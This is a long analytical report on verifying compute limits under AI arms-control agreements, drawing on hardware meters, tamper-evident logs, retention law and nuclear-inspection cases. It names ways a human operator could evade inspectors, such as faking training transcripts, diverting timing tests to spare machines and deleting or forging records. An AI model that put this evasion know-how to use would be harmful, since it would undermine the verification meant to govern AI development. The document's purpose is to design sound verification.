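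Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat these protections, but expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector could find. His defense against a manufacturer that secretly cooperates with the operator is weaker. Publishing the designs for the security hardware would let other states look for deliberate weaknesses, but would not rule out changes made during production.

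The transcript is the weaker part of the plan. Shavit builds on proof of learning, a method for showing who trained a model, and other researchers have published ways to defeat it. An operator under an arms agreement would be harder to catch, because it knows the run's true history and may be willing to use more computing power to fake a history than the run itself took. Shavit leaves finding a secure method as an open problem. Until one exists, inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, so that the operator has to submit its transcript before it knows what they will check.

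Another difficulty is that the plan would offer less protection for reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused in 2026. For ordinary training, an operator could commit to the data order before the run, which would make a false transcript much harder to construct. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts become the data, so nobody can list them in advance.

Snapshots would also slow training down. The example cluster would take one every 17 seconds, and all the other accelerators might have to wait each time. The run would then lose about 0.6% of its time if copying and hashing took a tenth of a second, and about 6% if they took a full second.

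The plan does not cover chips already in use that lack the necessary security features. In 2023, Shavit wrote that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without these features. He expects older chips to matter less as newer ones become faster, but 50,000 of the older chips would be enough for the whole example run. Some newer chips might also be exempt because they are used for scientific work unrelated to AI. The guarantee covers only chips the operator lets the inspector monitor.

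### Counters that can only increase

A simpler record would be a counter that the chip can raise but never lower. It could count hours, operations or snapshots. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes such counters among the components of verification hardware, along with secure meters, protected memory, clocks and tamper-proofing.

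One way to build the counter is with fuses, tiny connections that the chip can permanently change once. No software can restore them, but each fuse records only one step of the count. Counting ten years in days would take 3,650 fuses, and counting them in hours would take 87,600.

Flash memory can store larger numbers, but its cells wear out after a limited number of writes. A counter that saved its value every second would make 7.8 million writes during the example run. If the memory tolerates 100,000 writes, saving once an hour would let it last about 11 years. The operator might then cut the power just before each save so that the hour's use is never recorded. The designer could prevent this by adding each hour to the saved count at the start of that hour, so that an early shutdown would make the count too high instead of too low.

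Reading an hour counter at the start and end of a promised pause would show whether the chip had been working in between. The test would be simple if all the accelerators were supposed to be off, but in a partial pause, customer traffic would also raise the count.

#### Counting operations

Counting operations directly would avoid the uncertainty about utilization that makes energy estimates imprecise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares three ways to count them.

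| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many small security blocks | each block reduces an allowance as the chip computes | no single protective enclosure |
| One guarantee processor | a protected processor checks all instructions and data going in and out | one point of failure, unknown effect on speed |
| Existing performance counters | new logic compares the H100's own counts with a licensed maximum | accessible through firmware and intended for debugging |

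The first design, by Petrie, uses blocks that would need fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Allowances could also help after a run has ended, because whoever issued them would have a record of how much computing the operator had requested.

In variant B, each accelerator's meter would show about 1.5×10^21 operations for its half of the run. Adding the readings from both sites would give the total of 1.5×10^26 operations, but would not show that the two halves belonged to one run. The meters would also count inference and repeated calculations.

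A count attached to the model instead of the chip could follow the run to the second site, but the designer would have to prevent double counting. If two accelerators hold copies of a model that has already taken 100 units of work, and each does one more unit before they combine their results, the correct total is 102. Adding their two counts gives 202, because both include the same first 100 units. With thousands of accelerators and 780,000 iterations, this error would make the count meaningless. Ansari reports that the design with a guarantee processor is meant to track operations without counting any twice.

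Ansari classes these meters as technically plausible but without working prototypes, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment. If work had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, the meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari also argues that the meters need not be impossible to break, as long as inspectors can detect tampering afterward.

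### Timing tests for chips that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues try to do without trusted hardware. They send an accelerator a problem that takes a known amount of work and measure how long the answer takes. Each problem includes new random numbers, so the operator cannot prepare the answers in advance. If the average time over many rounds is short enough, the accelerator was probably available to do the work. A slow answer suggests that it was busy with something else, or that another machine did the calculation.

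The problems test different parts of the chip. Large matrix multiplications use the same circuits as most AI work. Long chains of calculations that cannot run in parallel show whether the chip worked without interruption. Another test checks whether data is in the accelerator's own memory or somewhere slower. Monfared and colleagues describe these measurements as indicators rather than proof.

The tests cannot reveal anything about a run that ended before the first problem arrived. They might help verify a promised pause, because the inspector would choose the times and keep the results, but the inspector would have to test the whole cluster at once. If each of the 50,000 accelerators instead received one ten-second problem a day, with the tests spread over the day, only about six would be working on a problem at any moment. The operator could then send all the problems to a few spare machines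 while training continued on the rest.

Short tests would also leave most of the day free for training. For a stricter test, the inspector could fill each accelerator's 80 GB of memory with random data and request a calculation on all of it at unpredictable times. An H100 can read its full memory in about 0.02 seconds, but fetching 80 GB from the host computer at 50 GB per second takes 1.6 seconds. An operator that had moved the data out to make room for a model would therefore answer too late. This test would suit only a complete pause, because accelerators with full memories could not serve customers either.

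## Which traces survive a deliberate cleanup?

An administrator who can delete a checkpoint can usually delete the job records too. The traces that survive a cleanup are mostly copies held by someone else and records in places that nobody thought to check.

Cleanup can take four forms. Deletion removes a record and often leaves a visible gap. A reset returns a count to zero, which can make one device look newer than others from the same delivery. Replacement removes the equipment that holds the record, but it creates new paperwork and requires people to do the work. Falsification substitutes false records for true ones, and an inspector may never notice them if they agree with everything else she finds.

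### Three operators compared

The next table compares three operators. The first is a company that hides a run from its own government and controls only its own site. The second also has help from the firms that supply and service its chips, servers, storage and software. The third is a state that also controls the utility and the carriers.

"Yes" means that an inspector could probably still find a version of the trace that the operator could not change. "Partly" means that she might find fragments, or would depend on a third party that the operator may not control. "No" means that the operator can remove or falsify the trace, though it may make mistakes. The "bears on" column uses short names for the four things to prove: busy, training, one run (above the limit) and date. The retention periods combine software defaults with assumptions about ordinary sites, and the ratings are untested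 judgments.

| Trace | Who can alter it | Outside copy | Typical retention | Bears on | Company alone | Company with suppliers | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility's meter readings | utility | yes | years | busy, date | yes | yes | no |
| Fuel and water bills | seller; operator's copy only | yes | years | busy, date | yes | yes | partly, if the fuel is imported |
| Satellite images | satellite's owner | yes | years | busy, date | yes | yes | yes, from foreign satellites |
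| Cooling and rack-power archives | operator | rarely | weeks to years | busy, date | no | no | no |
| Second-by-second accelerator readings | operator | fragments in fault reports | days to weeks | busy, training, date | partly | no | partly, if the supplier is foreign |
| Job-scheduler records | operator | rarely | months to indefinitely | busy, one run, date | no | no | no |
| Rented experiment tracker | operator, provider | yes | until deleted | training, one run, date | partly | no | partly, if the provider is foreign |
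| Supplier's repair records | supplier | yes | years | training (with power readings), date | yes | no | partly, if the supplier is foreign |
| Internal network counts | operator | no | until a restart, or up to a year in a database | training | no | no | no |
| Carrier's traffic readings | carrier | yes | a year or more | one run (by linking sites), date | yes | yes | no |
| Checkpoints | operator | only in rented backups | until deleted | training, one run | partly | no | no |
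| Drives' own logs | operator in part, manufacturer | no | life of the drive | busy, date | partly | no | partly, if the manufacturer is foreign |
| Accelerators' stored counts | operator in part, manufacturer | sometimes in repair records | life of the board | busy | partly | no | partly, if the manufacturer is foreign |
| Staff's memories | nobody, but an employer can press them to stay silent | with former staff | years | all four | partly | partly | partly |

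A company acting alone could destroy every record in its building and still be unable to support the idle claim, because the utility, the fuel seller and satellite companies would hold evidence of the power it used. The inference claim and the claim of ten separate runs would be much harder to disprove, because the operator can destroy most of the traces that bear on training, other than the supplier's fault reports.

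The state does better than the company with suppliers in some rows and worse in others. It controls the electricity record, but it may have bought its accelerators and drives from foreign manufacturers, which have no obvious reason to help it. A state that makes its own chips and drives would not have this weakness.

A copy counts as an outside copy only if someone other than the operator can refuse to delete it. A copy in a second data center run by the same company's administrators does not qualify. Neither does a copy in rented storage that the operator can empty with its own password, unless the provider keeps deleted files for some time. Outside records may also share a source. If the utility and the grid operator both read the same substation sensor, their agreement rules out a typing error but not a faulty or altered sensor.

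The most useful outside copies can expire quickly. A carrier may keep flow records for only a few weeks, while a utility keeps bills for years, so an inspector should ask the carrier first. Ideally, the agreement would let her order outside parties to preserve their records as soon as a suspicion arises, before she knows which ones she needs.

Satellites and other means of national intelligence matter more against a state. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Ten clauses in the database forbid interference with the other side's satellites and similar means, and seven prohibit concealment. All 17 are in treaties between two parties. An AI agreement among many states that banned concealment would therefore have no model in that database,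 though such a ban doesn't seem to require that there be only two parties.

### Why false records are harder to make than gaps

An operator can delete a record in one action, but a false record has to match every other record of the same events. To make its cluster look idle, the operator has to make the power, cooling, job, network and storage records agree, and the utility's readings would still contradict them unless the operator could change those too.

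The number of possible contradictions grows faster than the number of records. An inspector can compare 45 pairs among ten overlapping records, but only six among four. An operator can therefore make forgery easier by deleting most of the records before falsifying the rest. Short retention periods have the same effect because systems then delete records automatically.

Small errors are hard to avoid in a large forgery. Suppose an operator alters 10,000 entries and gets 1% of them wrong in a way that a comparison with another record would reveal. An inspector who checks 300 entries at random has a

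1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

chance of finding at least one of the errors. She would still have to show that it was more than an ordinary fault.

This argument fails when all the records come from one source. A program that invents a quiet quarter once and generates every record from it will produce records that agree. Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *Timestamps Are Not a Time Model*, make the same point about dates in computer logs: a forged sequence of times can be internally consistent, so checking the times against one another does not establish that they are genuine. They distinguish four powers an attacker may have over the evidence:

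- changing the dates and other attributes of files;
- deleting or delaying individual records;
- controlling one machine or one logging program;
- controlling all the sensors.

An operator in its own building starts out close to controlling every sensor. Heinzl and Nissl conclude that if it does control them all, records alone cannot establish that an unobserved event took place. An independent reading of the site's electricity use can therefore be stronger evidence than many consistent files from inside the site.

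The argument also fails if the operator labels a training job as inference from the day it starts, because it then never has to alter the records. The schedule, the budget and the weekly report would all agree with the label, because the engineers would have copied it into them. Only evidence produced by the work itself, such as the network traffic or the way one fault stops the whole cluster, would contradict the label.

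Genuine records also disagree, so a forger's records need not match perfectly. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers, of which only about 74% had clocks within ten seconds of a reference. The inspector can be sure which of two events at different sites came first only if their recorded times differ by more than the two clocks' possible errors added together. If each clock may be ten seconds off, she cannot order events that the logs place 15 seconds apart. This is a minor problem for variant B, because copying the checkpoint and restarting the run takes at least several minutes. It would matter more if she tried to match individual iterations at two sites.

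Intrusion detection software offers only limited help here. Of the 38 papers on detection systems that Heinzl and Nissl checked, 28 either treat the collected evidence as trustworthy or don't consider that it could be manipulated, and none specifies which of its conclusions would still hold if someone had deleted, delayed or forged records. The systems' designers were mostly concerned with attackers who break in from outside, whereas an inspector has to consider that the administrator may have tampered with the records.

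### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable by tying each entry to all the earlier ones. It relies on hashes, the same kind of short code that can identify a checkpoint file. With a good hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find different data that give the same code. The simplest version, a hash chain, works like this:

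1. The operator's software writes an entry, for example the day's accelerator-hours.
2. It combines the entry with the code of the entry before it and computes a new code from both.
3. At agreed times, the operator sends the latest code to someone outside.
4. An inspector later recalculates all the codes from the stored entries and compares the last one with the code that the outsider received.

A toy version shows why this works. Each day's entry is the number of accelerator-hours used, in thousands, and its code is the remainder when (31 × previous code + entry) is divided by 997. The first day uses 0 as the previous code. Suppose the operator later changes the day 2 entry from 1,200 to 150.

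| Day | True entry | Code | Entry after the change | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 203 | 1,200 | 203 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 514 | 150 | 461 |
| 3 | 1,150 | 135 | 1,150 | 486 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 400 | 1,200 | 314 |

The change on day 2 alters every later code, so the last one becomes 314. If a utility, a court or another government received 400 on day 4, the inspector knows that somebody has altered the history. (With a toy function like this one, the operator could easily find another false history that also ends in 400. With SHA-256 it could not.)

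The log's protection depends on sending codes outside the building (step 3), because an operator that keeps all the codes to itself can change an entry, recalculate the chain in seconds and present a log that looks intact. Even an operator that sends codes out can rewrite entries added since the last one, so hourly codes leave less room for tampering than monthly ones. The codes need not reveal the entries, but if there are few possible entries, the operator should mix in a secret random number. Otherwise, an outsider could try every possible entry until one matches the code.

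The outsider can also narrow down when an entry was written. A code received on May 3 shows that the entries it covers existed by that date. If the outsider sends the operator a random number on May 2 and the next entry must contain it, that entry cannot have been written before May 2.

An inspector cannot use a hash chain to check whether the entries were true when the operator wrote them. If the operator enters 150 on day 2 while the cluster works at full load, the chain is still valid. Nor can the inspector use it to detect an event that nobody logged, or a second, private set of records. Heinzl and Nissl therefore limit the guarantee to records already committed to the log, and it holds only if the part of the machine that does the logging is trustworthy.

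Still, the operator has to choose its lie before it knows which defense it will need. If it logged the accelerators as idle in May, it can hardly claim in August that they were serving customers.

For a run that has already ended, such a log helps only if somebody was keeping one at the time. Many developers were keeping one for their code, because Git, the most common system for storing versions of software, links each saved version to its predecessor by a hash. If the training code was on an outside hosting service, the operator could not quietly rewrite its history there, because the service and every engineer with a copy would have the old hashes. The dates in Git come from the engineers' own computers, so the host's record of when it received each version would be better evidence.

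### Records that the law already requires

Some outside copies exist because a law requires them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the computation used in training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. A provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training computation passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The example run would pass that threshold on its sixth day. Companies that signed the code of practice published under the act in 2025 agreed to keep their documentation for ten years after the model's release.

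These duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, so a secret run for internal use might never produce this documentation. The documentation is also the provider's own account. An inspector can compare its dated statements with other traces, but it doesn't supply those traces.

A separate European rule requires data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use and data traffic every year. The example cluster would certainly be large enough to be covered. At a dedicated site, the annual total would make it hard to maintain that the cluster was idle, but the five-day pause in variant A would change the year's electricity use by only 1.2%.

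California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, which is also the limit in the example. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. Developers must publish safety documents and, if they redact them, keep the full versions for five years. The act also protects some employees who report serious dangers, which may matter more to an inspector than the documents. U.S. export rules require exporters to keep transaction records for five years, so records of accelerators shipped abroad should outlast the run.

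All of these provisions concern totals, documents and transactions. They do not require an operator to keep the raw job records, power readings or network statistics that an inspector could use to check those totals. An agreement could add that requirement with little burden on operators, because these records take up little storage.

### When a missing record is evidence

A missing record does not show whether an event happened. Heinzl and Nissl distinguish "somebody logged in" from "a record of a login exists", and inferring one from the other requires assuming that the records are complete. An operator that cites an empty job database to support the claim that its machines were idle makes that assumption and should have to defend it.

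A gap in the records is more suspicious if honest operators rarely have the same gap. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a site hid a run, and she finds no job records older than six months. If 90% of cheaters and 30% of honest operators would lack those records, the odds of cheating triple from 1:9 to 1:3, a probability of 25%. Suppose instead that one project's records are missing for exactly 90 days while all other projects' records are intact, and that half of cheaters but only 1% of honest operators would have this gap. The same calculation gives 85%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a short gap in one project's records can be more suspicious than the loss of all older records.

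There are three common innocent explanations, and an inspector can test each of them:

- **Short retention.** Some monitoring software deletes detailed readings after 15 days unless someone changes the setting. A written policy from before the run, applied to every project, supports this explanation. A setting that changed the week after an inspection became likely does not.
- **Privacy rules.** European data-protection law tells companies not to keep personal data longer than they need it, and job records, door logs and customer requests all contain personal data. The same concern does not explain the loss of pump speeds or of job totals without names.
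- **Upgrades.** Moving to a new database or new servers often loses old records. The operator should have invoices and a plan for the move.

A duty to preserve evidence can override a privacy policy. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected, citing its users' privacy, and the general duty ended that autumn. An operator that truthfully claims to have been running inference would need logs like these to support the claim.

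#### What courts do about destroyed evidence

US federal courts treat careless loss of records differently from deliberate destruction. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it doesn't and the lost records can't be replaced, the court may order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The court may presume that the records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of them. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. That law could apply to a company that destroys records to hide a run from the US government.

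No such rule binds two states automatically. The International Court of Justice came closest to applying one in its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships, and because Albania alone controlled the area, the court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Britain refused to hand over its naval orders in the same case, and the court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal.

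An AI agreement could require operators to keep certain records and treat any loss of them as a violation, whatever the reason. Inspectors would then not have to prove what the missing records contained. The rule would also punish honest operators who lose records by accident, so the agreement would probably need a lesser penalty for those who report the loss promptly.

#### Iraq's unrecorded destruction

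Iraq shows what can go wrong when a state destroys the evidence that it complied. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles under international supervision. According to the UN commission that supervised this, Iraq instead destroyed large quantities secretly, and decided in 1991 to limit its disclosures so that it could keep some of the rest. It revealed the secret destruction in March 1992. In November 1997 it told the Security Council that it had kept no written or visual records because it had not expected to have to prove the destruction.

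The United Nations commission could dig up missile fragments in the desert, but it could not produce a complete count from them. In June 1996, it and Iraq agreed to give priority to the secret destruction, the missing documents and a full accounting of each type of weapon. A year later, the commission was still complaining that many of Iraq's declarations lacked documentary evidence. Documents did sometimes turn up. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, mentions a large cache of papers in its report on the *implementation of United Nations Security Council resolutions relating to Iraq*. The agency had assessed the papers' significance for the nuclear program in October 1995.

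The suspicion was reasonable, since Iraq had hidden some equipment during the destruction. But after the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The gap in the records was poor evidence that Iraq still had a stockpile, even though it was real evidence of concealment. A developer that erases a model to comply with an agreement, and keeps no proof, could likewise be suspected of still having it.

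### What nuclear inspectors found after a cleanup

Nuclear inspectors have often arrived after a site was emptied or rebuilt and still had some success, mainly because uranium and plutonium leave particles that are hard to remove.

The best-documented case is the workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran. In February 2003, Iran acknowledged making centrifuge parts there but denied having used nuclear material. (Centrifuges enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs need.) In March, Iran kept inspectors out of one building, saying it was a storeroom and that no keys were available. When Iran let them take samples in August, they found the premises considerably altered. Iran said it was turning the storeroom into a laboratory. The August edition of the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) warned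 that the alterations might make the samples less accurate.

The samples nevertheless contained particles of low- and high-enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. On October 21, five weeks after hearing the results, Iran admitted testing centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas. Inspectors had noticed in March that 1.9 kg of uranium gas was missing from two cylinders, and Iran had suggested that leaking valves and summer heat were the cause. The IAEA's November report under the same title records Iran's admission that the missing gas had gone into the centrifuges.

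Inspectors relied only partly on physical evidence. The agency's experts had argued for months that nobody could have developed centrifuges to that standard without testing them on real gas. Iran told inspectors in early October that it had scrapped the Kalaye centrifuges, but by the end of the month it had produced them from another location in Tehran. No detailed technical or accounting reports were available for the tests, so the man who had run them offered his personal notebooks. An inspector of a training run might similarly learn more from one engineer's notes than from an empty database.

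Inspectors could not tell from the particles alone how they had arrived. Iran attributed the highly enriched ones to contaminated parts bought abroad, and in November 2003 the IAEA was still investigating. Such explanations can be true. When inspectors found depleted uranium elsewhere in Iran that year, Iran suggested that some of it had come from foreign shipping containers. The IAEA compared the particles with samples from the countries concerned and agreed that this was possible.

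Particles can also survive far rougher treatment than a renovation. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes three sites with very different results:

| Site | What Iran did to it | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Varamin, a pilot plant for processing uranium until 2003 | demolished most buildings in 2004 | processed uranium particles in August 2020 |
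| Turquzabad, a store | scraped and landscaped the ground from November 2018 | several types of uranium particle in February 2019 |
| Lavisan-Shian, where Iran had worked on uranium metal | cleared and leveled the site in 2003 and 2004 | by 2021, judged a new visit to have no verification value |

Even at Lavisan-Shian, the IAEA reached a conclusion about the activity, but it stopped pursuing the matter in January 2022 because Iran had supplied too little information, the site was gone and too much time had passed. The agency reached a wider conclusion in a confidential report of May 2025, described in Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). It found that three of the locations had belonged to a structured, undeclared nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis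 of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025), this was the first time the agency had directly connected the four sites under investigation and the missing material.

After a takeover or a bankruptcy, AI inspectors could also find traces that the new owners can't explain. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Syria. In 2024 they took samples at a location allegedly linked to a suspected reactor site and found processed uranium, Energy Daily reported. By then the government had fallen, and the new authorities said they knew nothing that could explain it.

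#### North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA took samples of the plutonium and the waste, which should have matched if both came from that operation. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the samples matched neither each other nor the declared history of the fuel. The waste indicated additional plutonium, but the agency could not tell whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

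Inspectors can estimate when plutonium was purified even if the operator has rewritten the logbook. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, so the share of americium in a sample shows roughly how much time has passed since purification. The operator can reset that share only by processing the material again, which produces fresh waste.

The IAEA asked for operating records and for access to two sites it believed held waste. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. In April 1993, the agency's board found the country in non-compliance for refusing information and access, and did not have to establish how much plutonium was missing. The IAEA stressed that errors in declarations are common and that closer investigation normally resolves them. In this case, however, the major discrepancies remained after months of questions.

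North Korea removed the best remaining evidence, which was the fuel in the reactor. In May 1994, IAEA director Hans Blix warned that workers were unloading the fuel in a pattern that would, within days, make it impossible to select rods for later measurement (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Eight years later, the IAEA still could not verify North Korea's 1992 declaration.

Graphite offers another way to estimate past production. Many plutonium reactors contain hundreds of tonnes of it, with traces of boron as an impurity. Neutrons destroy one isotope, boron-10, and hardly affect the other, boron-11. The share of boron-10 that remains is

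e^(−cross-section × neutrons per cm²),

where the cross-section measures how readily the isotope absorbs a neutron. For boron-10 and slow neutrons it is about 3.84×10^-21 cm². After 10^20 neutrons per square centimeter, about 68% is left. The inspector can start from the natural ratio of the two isotopes, so she does not need to know how much boron the graphite originally contained. Steve Fetter, a physicist, proposed using such measurements to check declarations of past production in 1993. With samples from many points in the core, and other elements such as titanium where the boron has burned away, developers of the method expect errors of a few percent. To remove this evidence, an operator would have to replace the core.

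### Computation leaves no isotope

Data centers have no equivalent of the boron. An accelerator that has done 10^21 multiplications for training is in the same condition as one that has done as many for inference, apart from general wear, which both cause. Inspectors can't swab a server rack for residue from training or use decay to date it.

Nuclear inspectors can also rely on the fact that uranium missing from one place has to be somewhere else. They verified 302.7 kg of Iranian uranium in 2022 and traced a discrepancy back to laboratory experiments from 1995 to 2000. Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting can compare declared work with the hours a known number of chips could have supplied, but an unrecorded accelerator-hour leaves no material for inspectors to measure.

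Data centers also replace their equipment. The ground at Varamin still held particles 16 years after the demolition, but in that time a data center would probably replace its accelerators and drives several times for ordinary commercial reasons.

Another difference is that some substances are incriminating just by being present. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Once the laboratory identified high-enriched uranium at Kalaye, that finding contradicted Iran's declaration. Finding fifty thousand warm accelerators would contradict a declaration only if it said they had been off.

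The trace most like uranium dust is probably the model itself. Its weights carry statistical marks of the run that produced them, and some of these marks persist through a great deal of further training. But the operator takes the weights away on a disk when it leaves, while uranium dust stays behind.

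## How would an inspector combine the traces into a finding?

An inspector has to build her case from several traces, because no trace in a data center is as strong as uranium dust is at a nuclear site. Some traces last for years and others disappear when a machine restarts, so the order in which she collects them matters.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Six include challenge inspections, but only three would have inspectors rerun declared work to check it. Ansari considers on-site inspections possible today, although they take a lot of labor and can't monitor a site continuously. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have inspectors verify chip use on site at all times. Otherwise, an inspector has to reconstruct afterward what happened while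 no inspector was present.

### The order of an inspection

The inspector should contact outside parties first, before the operator knows she is coming. A preservation order tells a company to stop deleting certain records but doesn't yet require it to hand anything over, so an agreement could let her send one on a fairly weak suspicion. She should send orders on the same day to the carrier (whose flow records expire soonest), the utility, the hardware suppliers and any provider of rented backups or experiment trackers, because the operator is a customer of all these firms and one of them may warn it.

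She then arrives at short notice. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also recommends random timing, to make cover-ups harder. On arrival she gives the operator its own preservation order. The order should require the operator to turn off automatic deletion and leave equipment running unless she agrees to a restart.

In the first hours, the inspector copies the readings that a restart would erase, such as the switches' traffic counts and the accelerators' energy totals, along with any detailed measurements still in the monitoring database. She also records how much each system's clock differs from her own. The cluster can keep running while she does this, because new jobs only add to the counts, whereas shutting it down as a precaution would erase them.

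The inspector may need the operator's software to read some of the logs. The 1991 START I treaty dealt with a similar problem by requiring the United States and the Soviet Union to share almost all the telemetry from their missile tests, along with the playback equipment and format information needed to interpret it. An AI agreement could require the same for job, network and cooling logs.

The inspector can wait a day or two to read records in permanent memory, such as the drives' event logs and the accelerators' driver hours. She reads these from a random sample of machines and then compares all the evidence with the operator's declaration. She should get that declaration in writing before she reveals any evidence, because an operator that knows what the utility reported can adjust its account to match.

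Interviews are most useful once the inspector has contradictions to ask about, such as why supposedly idle machines drew 84 MW. But by then the staff will have had days to agree on their answers. Short, separate interviews on the first day, about only simple facts like who worked on which project, would make it harder for them to coordinate their stories.

Many people could know about a large training run. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest limiting interviews to an agreed list of topics so that employees don't have to disclose unrelated secrets. They also suggest requiring the operator to send many employees to an office the inspectors control, so that a whistleblower's visit would not stand out.

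### How many machines to read

Reading the permanent records of all 50,000 accelerators would take too long, and it is rarely necessary. Suppose that a share m of the machines carries some telltale mark, and the inspector wants a probability p of finding at least one of them. If she chooses machines at random, she has to read

number of machines = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − m).

If 1% of machines carry a mark, an inspector needs to read 299 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one marked machine. Each machine she reads has a 99% chance of being unmarked, so the chance that all 299 are unmarked is 0.99^299, or about 5%.

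| Share of machines with the mark | Machines to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The total number of machines hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. If a company owns a million accelerators and used 50,000 of them for the example run, readings from 59 accelerators chosen at random across all its sites would probably include at least one of those 50,000. The inspector may not be able to recognize it, however, because current accelerators store little that distinguishes training from other work.

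Sampling is more useful for detecting a cleanup. If the operator secretly replaced 2,000 of the 50,000 accelerators, 74 readings would give a 95% chance of finding at least one replacement. But a single new board could be an ordinary repair. A sample of 299 would contain about 12 replacements, and the inspector could ask for the repair record for each. If she found none, she could conclude only that replacements probably made up less than 1% of the accelerators.

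The inspector has to choose the machines herself, by serial number, from an inventory that the operator did not write. Shavit would have her check each chip's serial number against the one she asked for before she reads its log. An operator that did not want inspectors in the building could remove any storage from the chips and take them to a neutral site. Shavit assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, 299 chips would take a team of 15 about a week.

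Shavit also calculated sample sizes for his proposed chips, which would save hashes of the model they were training. To catch a run of 1.27×10^26 FLOP with 90% probability, inspectors would have to read about 60 chips a year from a stock of 100,000, or about 6,000 from a stock of 10 million. The 90% probability applies to runs that reach at least twice the limit. The example run exceeds the limit by only half, so fewer of its snapshots would be incriminating and the sample would have to be larger.

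An inspector cannot sample a chip that is missing from the inventory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The example run would need only about 1% of the remaining 4.5 million.

### Adding up the computing

Compute accounting puts the burden on the operator, which has to show what its accelerators were doing. The inspector then checks how much of their time is left over:

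unexplained chip-hours = active chip-hours − chip-hours of verified declared work

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to calculate the total. The inspector can count active chip-hours and assume that the declared work ran efficiently. She can estimate operations from power readings and limit how many of them the operator may explain as repeated calculations. Or she can accept only the hours in which the power or network pattern matched the declared work. Pattern matching needs detailed readings that operators seldom keep, and estimates of operations from old energy totals span a wide range, so counting chip-hours is usually most practical for a past period.

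A steady draw of 84 MW means that practically all of the example run's 108 million chip-hours were active. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours at 50% utilization. If the operator can account for all but, say, 20 million, the inspector can rule out a violation on these machines without knowing anything about the remaining work. (Training in 8-bit numbers could halve the 56 million, so she should leave a margin.)

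The account has to cover all of an operator's sites together. In variant B, each site was active for only 54 million chip-hours, so each would pass a separate test with a threshold of 56 million even if the operator could explain none of those hours.

#### Checking the declared work

An operator making the inference claim would declare all 108 million chip-hours as customer traffic. Suppose it divides them into 108,000 blocks of 1,000 chip-hours, each with its requests and answers. To hide 56 million chip-hours of training, it would have to invent at least 52% of the blocks. If the inspector picks five at random, the chance that all five are genuine is 0.48^5, or less than 3%. She can test each block by running some of its requests through the model that supposedly answered them.

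Checking five blocks works only if the operator has committed to every block before learning which five the inspector will pick. Otherwise, it could fabricate just those five. The operator should therefore first hand over a hash of each block, under a short deadline. If faking a block takes about as much computing as doing the work would have, the whole cluster would need 47 days to fake 56 million chip-hours, and could fake only 8.4 million in a week. But nobody seems to have shown that convincing blocks can't be produced with less computing.

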